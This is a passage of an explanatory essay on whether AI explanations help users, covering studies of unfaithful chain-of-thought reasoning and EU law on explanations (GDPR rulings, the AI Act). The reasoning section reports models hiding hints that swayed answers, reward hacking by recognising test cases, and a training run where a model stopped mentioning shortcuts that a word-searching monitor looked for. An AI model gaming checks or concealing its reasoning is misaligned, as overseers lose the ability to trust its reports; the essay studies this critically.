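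The researchers did not randomly assign which answers would seem supported, so the table does not prove that citations caused the difference. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have read its sources more generously. No group saw CORA's answers without sources, so it is unclear how much of the overall improvement came from the citations. The physicians also had to rate every source, while most people in the study by Kim and colleagues never opened one.

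Having a citation is also different from having a relevant one. The physicians judged that only 61% of the individual sources supported CORA's answer.

### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine took its responses as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this idea.

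Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, which makes the assumption more tempting. This text can affect the answer, because the model processes it while writing the rest. However, it can still omit other things that affected the answer. Researchers have tested for this by deliberately introducing an influence and checking whether the model mentions it.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed early chatbots several worked multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A. The chatbots then tended to choose A for the next question too, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In another test, a user's hint at a wrong answer cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

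Anthropic ran similar tests in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. It gave each model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

These tests show that written reasoning can omit the influence that decided the model's answer. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose influences that a model could follow without writing about them. Written reasoning is probably more informative when the model cannot solve a problem without writing down intermediate steps, as with a long calculation.

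An incomplete explanation might still help people predict what a model will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested this with 28 people, who predicted how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of a question. When they saw the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but the share of correct predictions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The explanations helped somewhat more with questions that had added context, where accuracy rose from 76% to 82%.

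Training can also make reasoning less informative. Developers often train models by rewarding outputs that pass an automatic check. A model may learn to pass by an unintended shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results without solving the problem.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for hacking, or taking shortcuts, had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. Among the cases where the model took a shortcut, the share in which it did not mention the shortcut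 rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silent. If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, by the end it was taking about 126, about 46 of them silent. Someone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have thought it was improving.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, although the evidence comes from only two runs. Google cited the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning, in the post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

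The same thing could happen in decision support. A lender that saw its assistant mention an applicant's postal district might penalise such reasoning in training. The assistant might then stop mentioning the district but keep using it, and the loan officer would read a more acceptable explanation of the same unfair decision. To detect this, the lender would have to change the district in test applications and see whether the recommendations changed.

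A model's reasoning can also become misleading when training does not penalise it for mentioning shortcuts. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained openly available models with a common penalty for drifting far from their original behaviour. The models learned to cheat while writing reasoning about solving the problem, so a person who read only the reasoning would have thought the attempt was honest.

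### Something to check

As Fok and Weld argued, even an unfaithful explanation can help with a single decision if it gives the user something to check. Suppose a language model reads a loan applicant's documents and recommends refusing the loan. It might write that "the applicant's overall financial profile suggests considerable strain". This only argues for the recommendation, and the loan officer can do little except agree or disagree. The model could instead write that the applicant owes $18,000, according to page 3 of the bank statement, and earns $40,000, according to the tax return, so debts are 45% of income. The officer can open both documents and redo the division. If the model misread the statement or invented the page number, the officer will find out, however the model reached its recommendation.

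Users can also check a chain of argument if each step follows from facts they already have, as in the LSAT questions that Cohen and colleagues used. The claim about Joe Torre looked just as logical, but nothing the reader could see contained the crucial fact.

The experience of the physicians who used CORA shows that even a real source is only a partial safeguard. A source can be accurate but concern a different kind of patient, or support one step of an argument but not the conclusion. The loan officer faces the same problem. The documents can confirm that debts are 45% of income, but not that people with such debts usually default. The model may also have left out a savings account that would change the assessment.

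Checking also takes up time that a fluent explanation is meant to save. A designer can make checking faster by showing the exact line of the bank statement beside the claim instead of a link to the whole document. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation so that people notice them first, but did not test this. An organisation that expects its staff to catch the model's mistakes has to give them time to open the documents, and could measure how often they do.

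## Does EU law require explanations?

EU law imposes no general duty to explain AI systems. Affected persons, such as a rejected loan applicant, can demand an explanation of some decisions so that they can challenge them. Their rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Users, such as the loan officer, have no such right, but the AI Act of 2024 will require companies that develop certain systems to make them understandable enough for people to oversee. Most of the Act's duties towards users do not apply yet.

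### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

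Articles 13 to 15 require a company that makes such automated decisions to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 13 applies when the company collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data from somewhere else, and Article 15 when the person asks what it holds.

None of these articles uses the word "explanation", but recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

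This gap started a long dispute. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the input features relate to the prediction.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision. Articles 13 and 14 require a company to provide the information when it obtains the data, before it has decided anything, so the information can only concern the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and Wachter and her colleagues concluded that it means the same thing. The omission of the right from Article 22 also looked deliberate,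 because the European Parliament had proposed including it there and the final text mentions it only in the recital.

The drafting history was good evidence for their view. The argument from timing was weaker for Article 15, because a rejected applicant can ask for information after the decision, when there are reasons to give. Wachter and Mittelstadt did not oppose explanations. The counterfactual method they developed with Russell was partly a proposal for how companies could give people more than the two authors thought the GDPR required.

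### When a score counts as a decision

For decision-support systems, the word "solely" was a bigger obstacle. If a loan officer signs every refusal, the lender can say that a person made the decision and that Article 22 does not apply.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final word on what EU law means, narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gives banks scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A bank refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that the banks made the lending decisions.

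In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", and that treating the calculation as mere preparation would have left a gap in people's legal protection. Under that reading, SCHUFA, the credit agency, would have owed OQ, the loan applicant, no explanation because it made no decision, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know SCHUFA's method.

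How much users rely on a system can therefore determine which law applies to it. Suppose officers at one bank refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while officers at another refuse 60. The score probably counts as an automated decision at the first bank but not at the second, although the court did not set a threshold.

The judgment concerned a score that one company calculated and another used, so a lender that runs its own model could argue that its case is different. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) reads the judgment more broadly, as covering any fully automated step that plays a determining role in the final decision. Even on this reading, Article 22 does not cover many decision-support systems. AlgoSoc's example is a public body whose algorithm picks out people suspected of fraud for human officials to investigate.

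### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU settled most of the older dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided on 27 February. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that CK could not be relied on to pay.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected anything beyond what it had disclosed. It had sent CK a score and said it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this information was not enough.

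That ruling was final, but it did not specify what the company had to hand over. Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done its duty. CK challenged this in a Viennese court, which appointed an expert to say what information CK needed. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
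- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a range of ages

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that this information was true, so Dun & Bradstreet would have to supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's.

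The phone company had refused CK a contract because of poor credit standing, but the score CK received indicated very good credit standing. The Viennese court saw clear signs that the information was false, and asked the CJEU what "meaningful information" has to include.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

The CJEU started with the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR stress that the information should be useful, the Romanian version that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish versions that it should be significant. The English and German words can mean both that the information is understandable and that it has some value. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them.

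The court then reasoned that people need the information mainly so that they can give their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. It concluded that Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure works and of its result. It cited recital 71 in support, though the recital still creates no duty by itself.

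The company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The person has to be able to understand which of their data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they should also understand how the company used it. The company has this duty even if its system is complicated.

Sending someone a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the lender with the neural network sent an applicant its thousands of weights, the disclosure would be complete, but the applicant could not use it. A lender using the five-line points table could probably satisfy the court by sending the table with the applicant's own points filled in. The judgment does not require readable models, but it makes them more attractive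 to a company that has to answer such requests.

The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful. A lender could not comply by citing a fact that the model never used, or by having a language model write a justification after the decision.

The court also suggested that, for a profile like CK's, the Viennese court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as "with debts below 40% of your income, you would have got the loan." A feature attribution chart is riskier, because Bilodeau and colleagues showed that it may not reveal how a change in the data would affect the result.

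A single counterfactual can still leave out what matters to the applicant. Suppose a lender's records wrongly show a missed payment. A letter saying that €15,000 more income would have changed the result may be true, but it gives the applicant no reason to suspect the mistake. The company must show which data it used, so the missed payment should appear in its answer. People can also get a copy of their data under another part of Article 15.

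The court said that if the phone company had acted on a different profile from the one CK received, CK was entitled to see the profile the company used, and Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the different result. The court did not adopt the expert's list or give a simple test of whether an explanation is true.

### Trade secrets

In its defence, Dun & Bradstreet raised a problem with explaining any commercial model. Details of the calculation may be trade secrets, and a list of other people's scores contains their personal data.

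The CJEU ruled that a company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court if it thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access that would endanger a trade secret, rather than requiring the interests to be weighed in each case.

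This arrangement could also deal with unfaithful explanations. CK has no practical way to test a scoring model, but a court that has the formula and a set of past scores can have an expert recalculate them. Few people will take a case that far. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna.

### What the AI Act requires for users

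The AI Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. A bank that buys a credit model is a deployer, and its loan officers are the users. The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment, education and law enforcement. The second is AI in products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, including many medical devices.

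Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that include the system's purpose, its accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. When appropriate, the instructions must also include the system's performance for particular groups of people.

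Article 13 is much less strict about explanations than about information on how often the system is wrong. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable". A provider of a black box that doesn't explain individual outputs could argue that there is nothing to describe, as long as deployers can still interpret the output. This flexibility is sensible because feature attributions have added little to users' accuracy.

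Article 13 is addressed to the organisation, while Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
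- interpret the output correctly, with the help of available interpretation tools
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Explanations are included only as one possible interpretation tool. The provision on automation bias applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, which is what decision support systems do. But it requires only that people be able to remain aware of the bias. An officer who is aware of it and still accepts every wrong recommendation would meet that requirement, though perhaps not the broader requirement for effective oversight.

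### The AI Act's own right to explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Lawmakers added this right during the negotiations, as the Commission's original proposal did not include it. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

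This right suits decision support better than the GDPR does, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. A rejected applicant could learn that the officer saw a risk estimate of 31%, that the bank normally refuses anyone above 20%, and that the officer found no reason to make an exception. But the required explanation may be less detailed, because the text refers to the system's role and not to its logic. The bank might comply without explaining how the system arrived at 31%.

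Article 86 also excludes critical infrastructure, and other EU or national laws can restrict it. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a person whose case falls under the GDPR has to use the GDPR. AlgoSoc argued in 2024 that, because of this overlap, the new right added little except in cases such as benefit decisions in which an algorithm plays a smaller part. The judgment in CK's case has since strengthened the GDPR right, which increases the overlap.

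Patients may get less from Article 86 than loan applicants do. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a patient generally cannot use it to ask about a diagnostic system that is high-risk as a medical device. Annex III does include emergency triage systems.

AlgoSoc also warned that companies might avoid the duty by declaring that their system is not high-risk. The Act exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. A lot of decision support could be described as preparing for a human assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which should keep credit scoring within the Act.

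The wording leaves a lot open, as questions that a Bulgarian court sent to the CJEU in November 2024 show (CJEU, *YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). According to Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the court asked whether Article 86 lets a consumer demand the algorithm as well as an explanation, and whether a judge has to carry out a human review. In *YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), the CJEU rejected a second request in the same dispute because it contained too little information.

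### Which of the seven requirements became law

The AI Act turned much of the expert group's voluntary 2019 guidelines into duties, but only for high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the subjects of Articles 9 to 15, which match the guidelines unevenly:

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Binding rules for high-risk systems |
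|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 on human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9 on risk management; Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 on data governance, alongside the GDPR |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13 on documentation, record-keeping and information for deployers; Article 86 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Partly, through the duty in Article 10 to look for and correct bias in data |
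| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty |
| Accountability | Partly, through documentation, records and Article 86 |

*Recital 27* in the Act's preamble repeats all seven requirements, calls them "non-binding ethical principles", and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. This recital is most of what the Act keeps of the requirement for societal and environmental well-being. A lender must keep records of how its credit model behaves, but Articles 9 to 15 do not require it to consider the model's effect on society in general. They also do not require it to consult the communities the model affects, which the guidelines encouraged under fairness.

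For systems that are not high-risk, nearly all of the seven remain voluntary. A few duties apply more widely, such as telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot.

### What applies now

Providers were due to meet most of the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed those requirements shortly before that date. Parliament approved the change on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The change came into force on 27 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

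| Rule | Who benefits | What they can expect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 and 22 | People subject to a solely automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People subject to a decision based on an Annex III system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployers and the people overseeing the system | Output they can interpret, and the means to override it | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for products |

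The regulation postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its start date did not change, and people have formally had this right since August 2026.

It is less clear whether applicants can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and lawmakers have postponed Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that lawmakers chose to leave Article 86 in force and that Annex III already lists credit scoring.

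The bank could also rely on the amended Article 111, under which the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this limit covers Article 86 too, so a bank that keeps using a credit model from 2026 without significant design changes might never have to answer a request under that article. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. Until a court rules on these points, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request wherever it applies.

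Lawmakers gave the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The law presumes that a provider who follows an official standard meets the corresponding requirement, so without standards, a provider has to work out alone what "sufficiently transparent" means for a credit model. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

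Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only postponed the problem. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could still agree that the delay solves nothing, since Articles 13 and 14 will take effect later with the same vague wording.

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. A company could then treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. People would keep the right to human intervention and to contest the result. According to a Council press release reproduced in the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, lawmakers gave priority to the AI rules because of the August deadline and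 adopted them without waiting for the rest of the package.

### Can informed people catch the errors?

Article 14 assumes that people who understand a system and can override it will prevent some of the harm it would otherwise cause. The experiments on overreliance give little support for this as a general rule. Explanations often made people more likely to accept wrong advice, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study followed a biased AI as readily as a fair one.

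In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm's advice, and others required meaningful human input. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies offer little protection.

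Green also argued that such policies can do harm by making it easier to justify using a faulty algorithm. An agency can answer criticism of the algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. That official may take the blame for a mistake they had little chance of noticing, while the people who bought or built the system avoid blame.

Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

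This criticism applies less to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on oversight alone, because the Act also requires providers to manage risks, check their data and test accuracy. Article 14 describes oversight as a defence against the risks that remain after those steps.

But Article 14 does not explicitly require the evidence Green wants. A provider could point to a training course, a warning about automation bias and an override button, none of which shows that anyone catches errors. A regulator could read the requirement for "effective" oversight more strictly. It could ask the provider to test loan officers on past applications, with some wrong recommendations included, and report how many wrong and how many correct recommendations the officers rejected. The unfinished standards would be a natural place for such a test.

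The 2026 regulation also weakened a related duty in Article 4 of the AI Act, which had required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers wanted to spare small companies the cost, but the change conflicts with the system of oversight's need for informed people.

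### Contesting a decision is a different purpose

The evidence against explanations as a safeguard for users does not count in the same way against the rights of affected persons. The CJEU based the GDPR right on people's need to understand a decision so that they can contest it, and that need does not depend on whether an explanation makes a loan officer more accurate.

Applicants can also find some errors more easily than officers can. A false record of a missed payment looks like any other record to the officer, but the applicant knows that they paid. Applicants also have more reason to look, and they have one case to study instead of forty in a day. CK could see that the explanation contradicted the refusal, but nobody at the phone company had any particular reason to notice this.

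This defence also has limits. Suppose a lender refuses 40 people because of false records. If 15% of them ask for an explanation and all who ask spot the mistake, the lender corrects six refusals and leaves 34 in place. Individual requests are also a poor way to find discrimination, since each applicant sees only one case. And whoever reviews a contested decision also sees the model's output and faces the same temptation to defer to it, although the reviewer does at least have new information, such as a bank statement proving that the applicant paid.

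Most of the experiments on explanations measured how well users decide, so they don't show how well explanations help people who want to contest a decision. Researchers could test this by having participants study the role of an applicant and then read a letter refusing the application, with errors planted in some of the files. Some letters would give only the result, and others would add the data used or a counterfactual. Researchers would then count how many participants find the error and can say what evidence would correct it.
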